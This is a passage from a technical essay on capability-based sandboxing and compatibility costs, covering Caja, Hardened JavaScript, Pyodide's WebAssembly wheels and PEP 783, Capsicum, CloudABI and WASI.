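A browser keeps a page's scripts away from the user's files, but it does not protect the scripts from each other. If a webmail site displayed a message with its scripts intact, a malicious message could delete the reader's inbox. *Caja* (Miller, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) describes the two usual defences. Most sites removed all scripts from such content. Some put the content in an iframe, a page nested within the page, which was safe but cut the content off from the surrounding application. Caja was meant to let the script run in the page itself with only the authority the site chose to give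 it.

The site first sends the script through a translator called the cajoler, which rejects anything that breaks rules it can check from the text alone. It rejects `eval`, which runs a string as code, and names that end in two underscores. In Firefox, one such name gave a script access to the object that another object inherited from, which let the script create more objects of the same kind.

JavaScript is too dynamic for a translator to catch everything this way. In a January 2008 draft of the same specification, Miller and colleagues judged it impractical to do any interesting analysis of a script safely in advance. So the cajoler rewrites the scripts it accepts and inserts run-time checks. These checks stop a script from reading another object's private data, for example, or from changing an object that its owner has frozen.

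The rewriting also removes free variables, which are names that a script uses without defining them. Most of a script's ambient authority comes from such names. Suppose that a widget contains this line:

```js
document.getElementById("total").innerHTML = text;
```

Neither `document` nor `text` is defined in the widget, so an ordinary browser would look for both among the page's global variables. Leaving out the inserted checks, the cajoler turns the line into something like this:

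```js
function widget(imports) {
  imports.document.getElementById("total").innerHTML = imports.text;
}
```

The site calls the function and passes it an `imports` object. If `imports` contains no `document`, the widget has no access to the page. Each widget has its own `imports`, so a weather widget cannot access the variables of a bank-balance widget. To let two widgets communicate, the site gives both a reference to the same object.

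A widget that can't change the page at all would be of little use, so the site gives it a substitute for `document`, a wrapper with familiar methods that passes acceptable requests on to the real page. The wrapper needs the same care as Java's `File`, because every element has a `parentNode` property that returns the element containing it, and code can follow these properties up to the whole page. A safe wrapper must not return any element outside the widget's own area.

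Miller and colleagues compare these wrappers to the device drivers of an operating system. They wanted sites to keep the trusted JavaScript small and to write most of their services in Caja. To support existing sites, they also allowed applications written in ordinary JavaScript to offer many services to widgets directly. They advised against this because programmers must then defend every one of those services against hostile callers and can easily make a mistake.

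### Cajita, Valija and strict mode

The stricter subset, Cajita, omits JavaScript's keyword `this`. In ordinary JavaScript, `this` refers to the object on which a function was called, so the same function can act on different objects depending on how somebody calls it. A hostile script can exploit that to run its own function against another object's private data. Cajita programs keep private data in local variables instead:

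```js
function Total() {
  var sum = 0;
  return caja.freeze({
    add: function (amount) { sum += amount; },
    read: function () { return sum; }
  });
}
```

Only the two functions can reach `sum`. A program can give other code `add` without `read`, and that code can then increase the total but not see it. Cajita is also simple enough that a browser could translate it itself. However, it uses more memory, because each object carries its own copies of the functions, and few JavaScript programmers wrote in this style.

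The 2008 design of full Caja restored `this` with restrictions. Miller and colleagues expected it to let most old code "port pleasantly and painlessly". The project then moved to a more permissive language called Valija, which covered nearly all of JavaScript. The cajoler translated Valija into Cajita and gave each widget its own changeable copies of the built-in objects, so a library could alter them without affecting other widgets. The tradeoff was that code in a Valija widget had no protection from other code in the same widget, as with CMS on KeyKOS.

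Valija also made code slower, because it simulated much of ordinary JavaScript on top of a language that already contained extra checks. The January 2008 draft had warned that sites would keep their trusted code small only if Caja's checks ran quickly, particularly for the most frequent operations.

Changes to JavaScript then removed much of the need for translation. The 2009 edition of the standard added an optional strict mode, which drops several of the features that Caja's designers had found hardest to secure. In strict mode, for example, a function called on its own no longer receives the page's global object as `this`. The same edition also let programs freeze objects. On browsers that supported both additions, later versions of Caja could run code with far less rewriting, and the browser did most of the checking at its normal speed. Older browsers still needed the translator.

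### jQuery, Prototype, MooTools and YUI

In 2008, a web developer was likely to use jQuery, Prototype, MooTools or Yahoo's YUI. These libraries hid the differences between browsers and made pages easier to change. Under Caja, developers had to use special versions of these libraries or accept that only part of each one worked.

Much of the trouble came from the 2008 rules, under which Caja froze JavaScript's built-in arrays, strings and functions. Prototype and MooTools added their own methods to all of these. The design required freezing them because two widgets that could both change the built-in array object could use it to communicate or interfere with each other.

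jQuery had a different problem. A typical line of jQuery looks like this:

```js
$("li").each(function () { this.className = "done"; });
```

jQuery calls the small function once for each item in a list, with `this` referring to that item. In the 2008 design, a function without a name that mentions `this` counts as a method, and a script may call a method only on the object to which it belongs. jQuery's call would break that rule, although nothing in the line is dangerous in itself. Plugins for jQuery ran into the freezing as well, since they add functions to an object from which all jQuery results inherit.

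The obstacles were conventions that people had adopted for convenience, when nobody expected scripts on one page to need protection from each other. The `File` class gave callers excess authority, but none of this code accessed a file or a server. Hiding a few methods would not remove these obstacles, so either somebody has to change the library or the designers have to build something like Valija, which imitates the old behaviour in private.

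Yahoo used Caja for applications that outside developers wrote for its pages. These developers had to submit JavaScript that the cajoler would accept. Yahoo had to translate every untrusted script before running it, so developers could not load a standard copy of a library from the web as they would on their own sites. A developer whose application was built around a library that Caja supported only in part might have to replace the library or rewrite the application.

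### Caja's end

Google archived Caja in January 2021, explaining in its notice that nobody was maintaining the project adequately and that reported vulnerabilities remained unfixed. It did not cite missing libraries as a reason.

Lack of maintenance is only part of the explanation, since Google could have paid for more. Keeping Caja safe took a lot of work because browsers kept changing. Each new feature available to scripts on a page might let a script escape the sandbox, so somebody had to review it and decide whether to wrap it. Joe-E's developers had the same task when a new version of Java appeared, but browsers change far more often. This is a compatibility cost in the broad sense, since it comes from fitting a capability system to an interface that others control, and it would exist even if every widget author wrote perfect Cajita.

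By 2021, sites also had good substitutes for Caja. Browsers let a site restrict what an iframe could do by sandboxing it, exchange messages with the iframe in a standard way, and limit where the site's own scripts came from. These features removed much of the isolation that Miller and colleagues had complained about in 2008, and browser makers maintained them, so sites didn't have to. Google had replaced Caja with iframes in Apps Script, a tool for extending its office applications, several years before Caja was archived.

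Library compatibility probably contributed to that preference, because jQuery runs unmodified in an iframe, but it is unlikely to have been the main reason Caja was archived. Compatibility problems were worst in the early years, before strict mode, and Caja lasted for more than a decade after its first specification. An iframe would also have taken less work to maintain than Caja, even if Caja had run every library perfectly. Early trouble with libraries may still have kept Caja's user base small, and a larger one might have persuaded Google to keep maintaining it. Testing that would need evidence from sites that tried Caja and gave it up.

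A page and an iframe exchange copies of data, whereas a site using Caja could give a widget a reference to a single object, which the widget could then call directly. Most sites apparently did not need this enough to accept Caja's drawbacks. As with KeyKOS on mainframes, coarse isolation that ran existing code satisfied most of the demand.

### Hardened JavaScript

Some of Caja's designers kept developing the strict-mode version, which became Hardened JavaScript. It is used in software that handles money, such as cryptocurrency wallets, where one malicious package among hundreds could steal a customer's funds. A program first calls `lockdown`, which freezes JavaScript's built-in objects. It can then load each package into a compartment, which has its own global variables and receives only what the program puts there. Hardened JavaScript doesn't need a cajoler because the JavaScript engine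 already enforces strict mode.

Many packages run without changes, but some still break, for reasons familiar from Caja. Packages that add missing features to the built-in objects fail if they load after `lockdown`. Developers can load them earlier, but then have to trust them, because nothing restricts what they do at that point. Packages that read the clock or generate random numbers can also fail, because compartments don't provide a clock or a source of randomness by default.

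Another failure comes from a rule of JavaScript that programmers seldom notice:

```js
"use strict";
Object.freeze(Object.prototype);

const point = {};
point.toString = () => "here";   // TypeError
```

The script gives the new object `point` its own `toString` without changing the frozen object that `point` inherits from. But JavaScript rejects the assignment because the inherited `toString` is read-only. A lot of older code overrides methods by assignment like this.

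Hardened JavaScript works around this by replacing the properties that packages most often override with pairs of functions that imitate normal assignment. By default, it leaves other properties unchanged, because the replacements make objects harder to inspect while debugging. A package that overrides one of those other properties will fail unless its user switches to a more permissive setting or patches the package. The language's maintainers decide which old habits to support by looking at what existing packages do, and Monty's developers face a similar choice when they write substitutes for parts of Python's library.

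## Compiled Python libraries missing from WebAssembly

Pandas mostly does arithmetic on tables, which needs no access to files or the network, so there is no reason for a capability system to forbid it. But much of that arithmetic runs in compiled extensions, which someone has to rebuild for WebAssembly.

A Python program can also fail under WebAssembly because the host lacks threads, subprocesses or sockets. Python builds for WASI have had no standard way to load a compiled extension from a separate file.

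### Installing a package in Pyodide

Pyodide is a build of the standard Python interpreter and reads a pure-Python package's source code as any other build would. A compiled extension contains instructions for one kind of processor and calls one operating system's libraries, so someone has to recompile its source for Pyodide with Emscripten, a compiler that turns C and C++ into WebAssembly for JavaScript hosts.

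Python projects distribute packages as wheels, which are archives with the systems they run on listed in the file name. Most wheels are on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public collection from which Python's installers download by default. Willison (2026), in *Publishing WASM wheels to PyPI for use with Pyodide*, describes how he published `luau-wasm`, a package containing an interpreter for the small language Luau. The interpreter is in C++, so he had to build this wheel:

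```
luau_wasm-0.1a0-cp314-cp314-pyemscripten_2026_0_wasm32.whl
```

Three tags follow the name and version. The first `cp314` means the standard Python interpreter, version 3.14. The second means that version's binary interface, the conventions by which compiled code and the interpreter call each other. The rest is the platform tag. When a user runs `micropip.install("luau-wasm")`, the following happens:

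1. micropip, a small installer that runs inside Pyodide, looks for the package in Pyodide's own collection and on PyPI.
2. It compares the tags on each wheel with the combinations that this copy of Pyodide accepts.
3. If one matches, micropip downloads the wheel and unpacks it into Pyodide's private file system, and Pyodide loads the compiled parts. In a web page, all of this happens again whenever the page loads.
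4. If none matches, the installation fails.

A pure-Python wheel has the tags `py3-none-any`, which match every platform. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Platform compatibility tags*, a project with an optional compiled extension can publish both compiled and pure-Python wheels, and an installer will use the pure-Python wheel if it finds no suitable compiled one.

On Linux, if pip, Python's standard installer, finds no suitable wheel for the latest version of a package, it downloads the source code and tries to compile it. That does not work in Pyodide, because developers build all its extensions on another machine. A participant in the discussion of *PEP 783*, the Python Enhancement Proposal that standardised Pyodide's platform tags, asked what an installer should do in this case. Hood Chatham, a Pyodide maintainer and the proposal's author, replied that it "should fail".

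Recompiling is not always enough either. *PEP 776* (Chatham, 2025), which covers Python's support for Emscripten, describes a common fault in C extensions. Many define a function with one parameter or none, and the interpreter then calls it with two arguments. The C standard leaves the result undefined. Most processors ignore the extra arguments, so nobody notices the fault, but WebAssembly stops the program. Python's developers first got round this by sending such calls through JavaScript, which also ignores extra arguments but made the calls slow. The interpreter now uses a newer WebAssembly instruction, where the host supports it, to check what each function expects and correct the arguments. KeyNIX had slower pipes because it reproduced behaviour that no correct program needed. Here the imitation was worth the trouble, because many real packages relied on extra arguments being ignored.

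### Linux tags and pyemscripten tags

A Linux wheel lasts much longer than a Pyodide wheel:

| | Linux | Pyodide |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a platform tag | `manylinux_2_24_x86_64` | `pyemscripten_2026_0_wasm32` |
| Meaning of the numbers | The oldest version of glibc, the system's C library, that the wheel supports | The year and patch number of one exact platform |
| Later systems | Run the same wheel | Need a new wheel |
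| Processors | Each type needs its own wheel | One wheel runs on all types |

According to Pyodide's *Platform Tags & Compatibility*, the 2026 platform uses Python 3.14 and Emscripten 5.0.3, and wheels built for one year's platform do not work on another's. In the *PEP 783* discussion, Chatham explains that Emscripten's developers do not promise compatibility even between minor releases, and that compiler settings can make two programs incompatible within a single release. Pyodide therefore could not use a tag that covers many versions, like those for Linux. It defines one platform for each version of Python, so it can adopt improvements to Emscripten without forcing package maintainers to build for every combination of Python and Emscripten versions.

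Emscripten may be more stable in practice than this suggests. In *Forwards/backwards compatibility between Emscripten versions?* (John, 2026), Sam Clegg confirmed in a reply that there were no official guarantees, but wrote that mixing object files from different versions should almost always work. So Pyodide probably rejects some wheels that would run. This makes little difference for most packages, because their maintainers already build new wheels for each version of Python. But it is a loss for packages such as `cryptography`, which use a restricted part of Python's binary interface so that one wheel works with many versions.

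### Threads, subprocesses and sockets

A package can install correctly in Pyodide and still not work. Chatham lists Python's modules for threads, multiple processes and sockets as present but not functional. A script that uses them imports them without error and fails later, possibly after doing part of its work. Monty's users have an easier time because they get an error at the import.

Pyodide lacks threads partly because its developers wanted it to support compiled packages. Emscripten can support threads, but its developers consider it experimental to combine them with loading separate compiled libraries, and programs that do both may crash. Threads also need shared memory, which browsers allow only if the website sends special security headers. Pyodide's maintainers built Python without threads, and compiled extensions for Pyodide are not allowed to use them.

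Subprocesses are missing because Emscripten has no `fork` and a web page cannot start other programs. Pyodide's *FAQ* warns that any package that calls `subprocess.run()` will fail. The testing tool pytest works in Pyodide but cannot spread its tests over several processes. Node.js can start programs, so Pyodide could pass such requests to it when running there. Chatham wanted to add this but said in the *PEP 783* discussion that it was hard and not yet a high enough priority.

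Pyodide also does not support packages that open their own sockets, which would rule out a database driver that connects directly to its server. The libraries `requests` and `httpx` work because they have Pyodide-specific code that sends web requests through the JavaScript host.

Of these features, only sockets are mainly a question of authority, because browsers deliberately prevent pages from opening arbitrary connections. A script that uses threads to add up columns faster needs no outside access. It would fail even if its user trusted it completely, for the same sort of reason that a package fails when nobody has built it for WebAssembly.

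### The sales script in Pyodide

The script that totals sales gets further in Pyodide than in Monty. `import pandas` succeeds because Pyodide's maintainers have built pandas and NumPy, though users must accept the versions they chose. xlwings Lite, a spreadsheet tool based on Pyodide, lists this restriction in its *Limitations*. If the host has placed `sales.csv` in the private file system, `read_csv` also works, as does everything up to the totals.

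In a browser, `requests.post` may fail because code in a page can normally read a reply from another site only if that site's server sends a header permitting it. xlwings Lite's developers say their users often run into this. A company's internal reporting service may well not send the header if its developers expected calls only from ordinary programs. Editing the script cannot fix this. Either whoever runs the service has to make it send the header, or the host has to offer a function that sends the figures by another route. The script also looks for `API_TOKEN` in the environment variables, but a browser page has none to pass on.

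The server's header does not matter under Node.js, where Pyodide also has a `python` command that behaves much like the ordinary one but runs more slowly. The sales script would probably run under it unchanged, because the command copies in all the machine's environment variables and mounts nearly all of its file system. However, this also lets the script open any of the user's files by name, just as `cp` can. Chatham writes that Emscripten and WASI are the only platforms Python supports that offer meaningful sandboxing. The `python` command gives up most of that protection for compatibility. This is reasonable for its main purpose, which is to let package maintainers test their own code, but unsuitable for code from a model that the user does not trust.

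### Python under WASI

The sales script would stop at `import pandas` on an ordinary WASI build of Python. On Linux, the interpreter opens an extension's file while the program is running, which is called dynamic loading. Emscripten's developers implemented this in JavaScript, but WASI is a shared standard, so its contributors must first agree on how dynamic loading should work. *WebAssembly and its platform targets* explains that, until they do, the only real solution is to link each extension into the interpreter.

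Someone who wanted pandas would then have to compile a Python interpreter containing pandas, NumPy and whatever else the script needed, and compile it again to add another package. Python's packaging tools are designed for adding packages to an interpreter the user already has. The capability principle doesn't require this limitation, since a host could give the interpreter an extension file just as it gives it a data file.

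WASI support has progressed more slowly than support for Pyodide. In *Python Enhancement Proposals (PEPs) for WASI*, Cannon (2025) reported in April that he and other developers wanted to let projects upload WASI wheels to PyPI. Installers could not use such wheels as they were, because dynamic loading was still missing. Cannon thought Pyodide, which needs a modified pip, had helped establish that PyPI could accept wheels that ordinary pip cannot install. In November he drafted a proposal to define Python's support for WASI. After PyPI began accepting Pyodide's wheels in 2026, Pydantic, the company behind Monty, still described WASI support as ongoing work.

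WASI builds also lack many system features. PyMode, a project that runs Python 3.13 compiled for WASI on Cloudflare's servers, has no sockets, threads or subprocesses, according to its *Limitations*. Programmers instead use PyMode's own modules for network connections and web requests, and can run work in parallel by starting more copies of the environment. These modules are a reasonable substitute in new programs, but the sales script and every library that makes network calls would have to be changed to use them.

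### PyPI accepts Pyodide's wheels

Until 2026, Pyodide's own maintainers built and hosted nearly all the compiled packages that ran in it. The April 2025 draft of *PEP 783* (Chatham, 2025) puts the collection at 255 packages, including NumPy, SciPy, pandas, Polars, scikit-learn, OpenCV and PyArrow. By June 2026 there were over 300. The announcement of Pyodide 314.0, which Willison quotes, called building and hosting them a significant burden and a major bottleneck, because the maintainers had to review each new package by hand.

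The collection also delayed Pyodide's upgrades to new versions of Python. The maintainers waited about six months after each release, and in April 2025 they were still finding packages that did not build on Python 3.13, released the previous autumn.

Projects could not publish their own WebAssembly builds on PyPI, which did not accept the platform tag. Some used other hosts. Others, Chatham noted, labelled their compiled wheels `py3-none-any`, as if they were pure Python. PyPI would accept these wheels, but an installer on Linux could also choose one, and its compiled part would not load there.

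The code that allowed these uploads went into PyPI on 21 April 2026, after PEP 783 was accepted. Pyodide 314.0, released in June, could install the new wheels directly. On 13 June Willison searched PyPI's public records and found 28 packages with the new tags.

The count of 28 overstates early adoption a little. One package exists only for testing, `onnx-weekly` is a frequent build of `onnx`, three are parts of a single project called arro3, and Willison made `luau-wasm` himself to try out the system. The list does include `pydantic_core`, the compiled part of a very widely used library for checking data. NumPy, pandas and SciPy were absent, so Pyodide users still had to get them from the maintainers' collection. But Willison counted less than eight weeks after PyPI's change, and projects usually add a new platform when they next make a release.

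According to Chatham's 2025 draft, about 60 packages, including NumPy and pandas, were already testing their code against Pyodide automatically. This is encouraging because these projects have already solved most of the technical problems, and uploading the resulting builds should take little more work.

### The objections of pip's maintainers

One of pip's maintainers questioned the proposal, though he said he did not oppose a new tag. Ordinary pip does not work in Pyodide, so Pyodide's tools include a modified copy. He argued that it was misleading to standardize installer support for the new wheels if an installer could follow the standard and still not work. Pip's developers might also unknowingly break the modified copy at any time. Chatham offered to describe the extra changes in the proposal, but the maintainer did not want it to grow and pressed for a clear statement of its limited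 aims. Chatham's main goal was to let projects upload to PyPI.

The maintainer then asked why Pyodide could not have a separate index. Raspberry Pi users already had one for their wheels. Chatham agreed that a separate index would work but did not want to run one. Other participants preferred PyPI because a project could then treat Pyodide as one more platform and upload all its wheels together. A library maintainer added in the *PEP 783* discussion that separate collections did not save projects much work, because project maintainers often ended up maintaining the outside build instructions too.

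Another worry was that Pyodide would develop its own tools and habits and split Python's users, as the separate packaging system conda had. Chatham shared this concern but thought a permanent split unlikely, because Pyodide's own tools were not very good and users would move to the standard ones as soon as those worked. He had called one of them, micropip, "a low quality installer". The developers of uv, a newer installer, had told him they were willing to support Pyodide.

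Another participant doubted that users could learn much from a tag, since code for the web usually has to be designed for it. He asked whether a wheel with the new tag was guaranteed to run both in browsers and under Node.js. Chatham replied that the tag meant only that the compiled parts would load. Of about 260 packages in the collection, he named five that needed special code under Node.js or did not work there, including matplotlib, which can save a chart to a file but cannot show an interactive one. That failure rate is low, but Pyodide's maintainers had chosen and adapted those packages, and wheels built by other developers may fail more often.

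The most important objection for the future of the library gap was that PyPI accepts a project's wheels only from the project itself. The pip maintainer pointed out that Pyodide's developers therefore could not build matplotlib and upload it for a team that lacked the knowledge or interest to do so. None of the replies solved this problem.

### Who builds the packages now

The new arrangement moves much of the work to the maintainers of each package. The company Pydantic published a guide to doing this work for `pydantic_core`, which is written in Rust. For each version of Python, its developers have to use matching versions of Emscripten and the Rust compiler. For Python 3.13, Pyodide's tool selects an experimental Rust release from February 2025. For Python 3.12 and 3.13, their build tool still produced an older tag that PyPI rejects, so they had to override it. Testing needs a special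 environment with the modified pip, a separate list of dependencies for each Python version, and rules to skip tests that use threads.

Pydantic's guide describes the process as "pretty convoluted". The company can manage it because it employs specialists, and it already produced 119 wheels in a single release. The process is demanding for a volunteer with one small package, especially if that package depends on large C libraries that somebody must convert first. Packages with simpler needs can use cibuildwheel, an automatic build tool. Its *Maintaining Pyodide support* (2026) describes how the tool's developers update it for each new Pyodide platform, so that package maintainers do not have to follow every change.

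Pyodide's developers still define each year's platform and maintain the tools. Much of this work depends on Chatham, who wrote both proposals and also maintains Rust's support for Emscripten. He described his Rust role as lucky for Pyodide, because it lets him keep the two in sync. If he stopped, others would have to take over several connected jobs.

Even so, this work is easier to share than the work of taming. In Joe-E, one wrongly approved method could let untrusted code escape. A badly built wheel in Pyodide may crash the program or give wrong answers, but its compiled code can reach only what the host supplies. Pyodide can therefore accept builds from strangers without putting the host's files at greater risk.

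The gap is closing unevenly for Pyodide. It already has the popular data libraries. Threads and subprocesses were still missing after PyPI opened to Pyodide wheels, and more wheels will not add them. Support for less popular compiled packages depends on whether their maintainers see a reason to do the extra work. Chatham describes the main use of Pyodide as running Python in web pages in place of JavaScript, and a maintainer whose users all run Python directly on Linux gains little from that.

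Someone who runs an agent may need whichever package the model's code imports. If that package has no Pyodide wheel, they can build one or have a coding agent build it, as Willison did for `luau-wasm`. They can also switch from Pyodide to a container, as some products have, and run the package's existing Linux wheel there.

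## Porting tools from Capsicum to WASI

WASI leaves out many of the system functions that Unix programs call, so a tool that compiles for WebAssembly may still fail under WASI. WASI's treatment of files goes back to Capsicum, the capability extension to FreeBSD. CloudABI, which came between the two, made Capsicum's restrictions compulsory and attracted few users.

### Capability mode in FreeBSD

A program that uses Capsicum opens what it needs, then calls `cap_enter` to enter capability mode. Neither the program nor any process it starts can leave this mode. In capability mode, the kernel refuses any request that uses a global name, such as a file path, process ID or network address. It also blocks access to all but about 30 of some 3,000 system settings. Files and connections that are already open keep working.

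Suppose that a C program opens a month's sales figures by name:

```c
int fd = open("/srv/sales/may.csv", O_RDONLY);
```

If it does not know at the start which month the user will want, it can open the directory first and find the file later:

```c
int dir = open("/srv/sales", O_RDONLY | O_DIRECTORY);
cap_enter();
/* ... later, perhaps deep inside a library ... */
int fd = openat(dir, "may.csv", O_RDONLY);
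```

`openat` is a standard Unix call that opens a file relative to a directory that is already open. In capability mode it accepts only names below that directory, so `/etc/passwd` and `../etc/passwd` both fail. Watson and colleagues considered allowing `..` as long as the path stayed inside the directory, but two cooperating sandboxes could rearrange the directories during the lookup and escape. They therefore banned `..` altogether, which also blocks programs from using it harmlessly.

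The edit itself is small, but as in Joe-E, other functions may have to change so that `dir` reaches the code that calls `openat`.

### Line counts for four programs

Watson and colleagues converted four existing programs and counted the lines they added:

| Program | Purpose | Lines added | Structure before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tcpdump` | Prints network traffic | 2 to enter capability mode, about 10 in all | Opened its inputs early, then ran a loop |
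| `dhclient` | Obtains a network address | 2 | Already split into privileged and unprivileged processes |
| `gzip` | Compresses files | 409, about 16% of the program | A single process |
| Chromium | Web browser | About 100, in 4.3 million | Already split into many processes |

The extra lines in `tcpdump` stopped it from reading the user's terminal, where a compromised copy could have captured key presses. The two lines in `dhclient` left it with more access than it needed, since it could still write arbitrary messages to the system log and alter its database of addresses.

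`gzip` took the most work because nobody had split it into separate processes before. In the new version, one process opens the input and output files and passes their descriptors to a sandboxed process that does the compression. Most of the 409 lines pack and unpack messages between the two. The sandbox added 2.4 milliseconds to each run, but the new version seemed faster at first because it was using the wrong compression level. The developers found that `gzip` kept the user's chosen level in a global variable, and its value never reached the sandbox. The compiler could not catch this because the variable existed in both processes.

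Chromium's Capsicum sandbox needed 100 lines of code, compared with 22,350 for its Windows sandbox and 11,301 for one of its Linux sandboxes. But Google's engineers had already separated the code that displays pages from the rest of the browser and written the messages that connect the two. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that the change could not have been so small without that earlier work.

The line counts suggest that a program's existing structure matters much more than its size. But Capsicum's designers chose the four programs, so the counts can't show how much work a typical port would take. They also leave out the time developers spend finding out what a program depends on. Watson and colleagues often found it best to run the program and trace what failed, and they gave capability failures their own error code to make this easier.

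### CloudABI removes `open`

Capsicum is voluntary, so a developer who forgets a dependency learns of it only when the program fails after `cap_enter`, as `tcpdump` did when it looked up internet names. Ed Schouten's CloudABI made the restrictions mandatory. The project's README, Nuxi's *CloudABI*, describes a Capsicum-based interface for Unix-like systems in which a program never has ambient authority.

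Whoever starts a CloudABI program hands it open descriptors. A web server, for example, receives a listening socket, the directories that contain its pages, connections to its databases and an open log file. It can accept connections on the socket but can't create another socket.

CloudABI had only 49 system calls. Its C library, cloudlibc, omitted `open`, `fopen`, `stat` and `mkdir`, so programmers had to use `openat` and similar functions. A call to `open` would have stopped a program from building, whereas a developer using Capsicum might have discovered the call only at run time.

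Schouten also left functions out of cloudlibc for reasons unrelated to capabilities. These included `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits, and `strtok`, which is unsafe in programs with several threads. Both are common in older C code. Cloudlibc had no signal handlers or `setlocale` either. Someone porting a library to CloudABI therefore had to adapt it to several changes at once, only some of which the sandbox needed.

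### Why CloudABI ended

According to Nuxi, CloudABI "never got enough traction to be sustainable". *CloudABI and its successor, WebAssembly WASI* (Kortela, 2020), a mailing-list post from October 2020, quotes a notice on the project's page saying that CloudABI was unmaintained. Schouten now directs interested readers to WASI.

The README does not explain why few people adopted CloudABI. Compatibility is a likely cause, since developers had to build every program, and every library it used, against cloudlibc. But CloudABI also came from a small company, and it was meant for networked services in the cloud, where operators could already run an unmodified Linux server in a container. WASI may have drawn away some of the remaining interest after Mozilla's *Standardizing WASI* (2019) announced it that March. Nobody appears to have asked the developers who looked at CloudABI why they did not use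 it.

### From CloudABI to WASI

The documentation of Wasmtime, a WebAssembly runtime, describes WASI as "greatly inspired by and directly derived from CloudABI". The WASI Subgroup's *WebAssembly System Interface* names POSIX and CloudABI as the major influences on the first version. WASI's C library, wasi-libc, also contains code from cloudlibc, CloudABI's C library. wasi-libc's *WASI libc "bottom half"* identifies the cloudlibc revision that the code came from, and wasi-libc's licence file still listed the code in September 2026.

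WASI adopted the rule that a program must hold a descriptor for a directory before it can open anything inside it. Wasmtime's *Additional background on Capabilities* credits CloudABI and Google's Fuchsia operating system with this approach. Like Capsicum, the first version of WASI also attached rights to each descriptor, such as the right to read or write.

But WASI's developers reversed CloudABI's most disruptive decision, and wasi-libc has `open`. Suppose that a user starts a program with this command:

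```
wasmtime run --dir /home/ana/sales::/data report.wasm
```

Wasmtime opens Ana's `sales` directory and gives it to the program under the name `/data`. WASI calls this a preopened directory. *Preopens*, part of the documentation for another WebAssembly project, describes how wasi-libc uses these directories to resolve paths. When the program starts, wasi-libc gets the name of each preopened directory from the host, beginning with descriptor 3, and records it in a table. If the program later calls `open("/data/may.csv")`, the library finds `/data` in the table and calls the host to open `may.csv` relative to descriptor 3, so the host never receives an absolute path.

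The compatibility layer in wasi-libc is small, and it is safer than the one in KeyNIX, whose keeper had a key to the whole file system. It is part of the confined program and has only the descriptors the program already holds. But as with old programs on KeyKOS, any library inside the program can still open `/data/may.csv` by name.

### When an imitated path misleads

The imitation also fails in places. In June 2026 a developer filed *WASI preopen ambiguity in POSIX-like runtimes can break path equivalence*, a report to Wasmtime's maintainers. The developer had given a program one directory as `/` and another as `/lib`, and the first directory contained its own `lib`. The program got the second directory's file when it opened `/lib/marker.txt`, but the first directory's file when it opened `/` and then looked for `lib/marker.txt` inside.

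On Unix, both routes lead to the same file. According to *WASI preopen ambiguity in POSIX-like runtimes can break path equivalence*, neither Wasmtime nor WASI is at fault, because WASI treats the two directories as independent capabilities and has no single tree of files. The program can't escape its sandbox either, since the user granted both directories. But a user who expects the second `/lib` to hide the first may leave files exposed. The developer proposed warning users about overlapping names, which would be much simpler than building a true Unix-style tree.

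A programmer working with Haskell's directory library ran into a related problem when finding the real path of a file. *wasm wasi realpath issue* attributes the confusion to the way wasi-libc presents preopened directories as parts of a larger tree. It advises anyone who can't choose the preopened directories to patch the runtime to imitate a root directory. Under CloudABI, the programmer would have found a function missing instead of getting a misleading path.

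### Calls that WASI leaves out

WASI has no `fork` or `exec`, so a program can't start another program in the usual Unix way. An early design note, *Why not a more traditional set of POSIX-like syscalls?*, gives a reason that concerns startup overhead more than authority. WebAssembly can isolate many programs inside one operating-system process, so each can start with little overhead. `fork` would be difficult to provide unless each program had its own process, which would lose this advantage.

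The designers omitted other calls on similar grounds:

- `mmap` makes a file appear as part of a program's memory. WebAssembly's memory does not support this, but wasi-libc imitates it for programs that only read and write files in simple ways.
- `dup` duplicates a descriptor, mostly in preparation for `fork`, so the designers saw little need for it.
- Unix-domain sockets connect programs on the same machine and can carry descriptors between them. The designers preferred to pass descriptors as arguments to ordinary function calls.

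An early copy of wasi-libc's *WASI libc "top half"* also listed threads, signals, time zones and terminal control as missing. One terminal function was absent "because cloudabi lacks it". Developers have since worked on some of these gaps, but recompiling is still not enough to port a command-line tool that starts helpers, catches Ctrl-C and draws on the terminal.

The first version of WASI had little support for networking. Like CloudABI, it could let a program use sockets that the host had already opened. Version 0.2 added functions for creating sockets.

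### Declaring imports

In version 0.2, developers compile a tool into a component, a WebAssembly program with a formal description of what it needs and what it offers. They write this description in a small language called WIT. A tool that reads sales figures and posts the totals to a reporting service might have this one:

```
world sales-report {
  import wasi:filesystem/preopens@0.2.0;
  import wasi:cli/environment@0.2.0;
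  import wasi:http/outgoing-handler@0.2.0;
  export post-totals: func(file: string) -> result<string, string>;
}
```

A user who inspects the component can see that it may read environment variables, use files and make web requests. WASI's designers split some Unix calls to make this kind of inspection more informative. For example, the Unix call `unlinkat` can remove either a file or a directory, while the first version of WASI has a separate call for each.

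The list shows only the kind of access, not which files the tool will read or where it will send the totals, so the user still has to decide those separately.

WASI's design principles allow some imports to work without a handle, the unforgeable reference that identifies a particular file or connection. The designers want to use such imports sparingly, but argue that they are still consistent with capabilities because whoever assembles the program can refuse them or replace them with restricted versions. They apply this argument to networking in version 0.3.

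### What version 0.3 changed

The WASI Subgroup, which sets the standard, released version 0.3.0 on 11 June 2026, mainly to let components wait for slow operations, such as web requests, without blocking each other.

WASI's account of the release explains the difficulty with a chain of three parts. Component A calls component B, which calls the host and waits for an answer. In version 0.2, B could not pass the host's wake-up signal on to A, because the object representing the signal belonged to B alone. B had to keep checking for the answer on A's behalf, and in practice A was often never notified that it had arrived. In version 0.3, the runtime schedules all the components together.

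This simplifies new code. To open a network connection in version 0.2, a tool called `start-connect`, waited, and then called `finish-connect`. In version 0.3 it makes a single call:

```
connect: async func(remote-address: ip-socket-address)
    -> result<_, error-code>;
```

An author who moves an existing tool to WASI 0.3 has to replace every use of the `wasi:io` package, which no longer exists. To write to a file, the tool used to receive a stream and write into it, but now it passes its own stream to the host. *WASI 0.3*, by the Bytecode Alliance, the organisation behind Wasmtime, describes most of the changes as mechanical.

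Authors do not have to move from WASI 0.2 to 0.3 at once. Wasmtime's web server runs components of both versions, and Bytecode Alliance's *Migrating from WASI 0.2 to WASI 0.3* recommends the change mainly to authors who want components that can wait together, simpler web interfaces or newer tools. Many authors could not yet move in October 2026, when WASI's *Language support* showed that the tools for C, C++, C# and Python still produced version 0.2 at most. Support for JavaScript was experimental, support for Java and Swift was only planned, and Rust's dedicated target required an unstable compiler. If an author mixes tools built for different versions, the component may fail when it starts, with an error that mentions only a wrong type.

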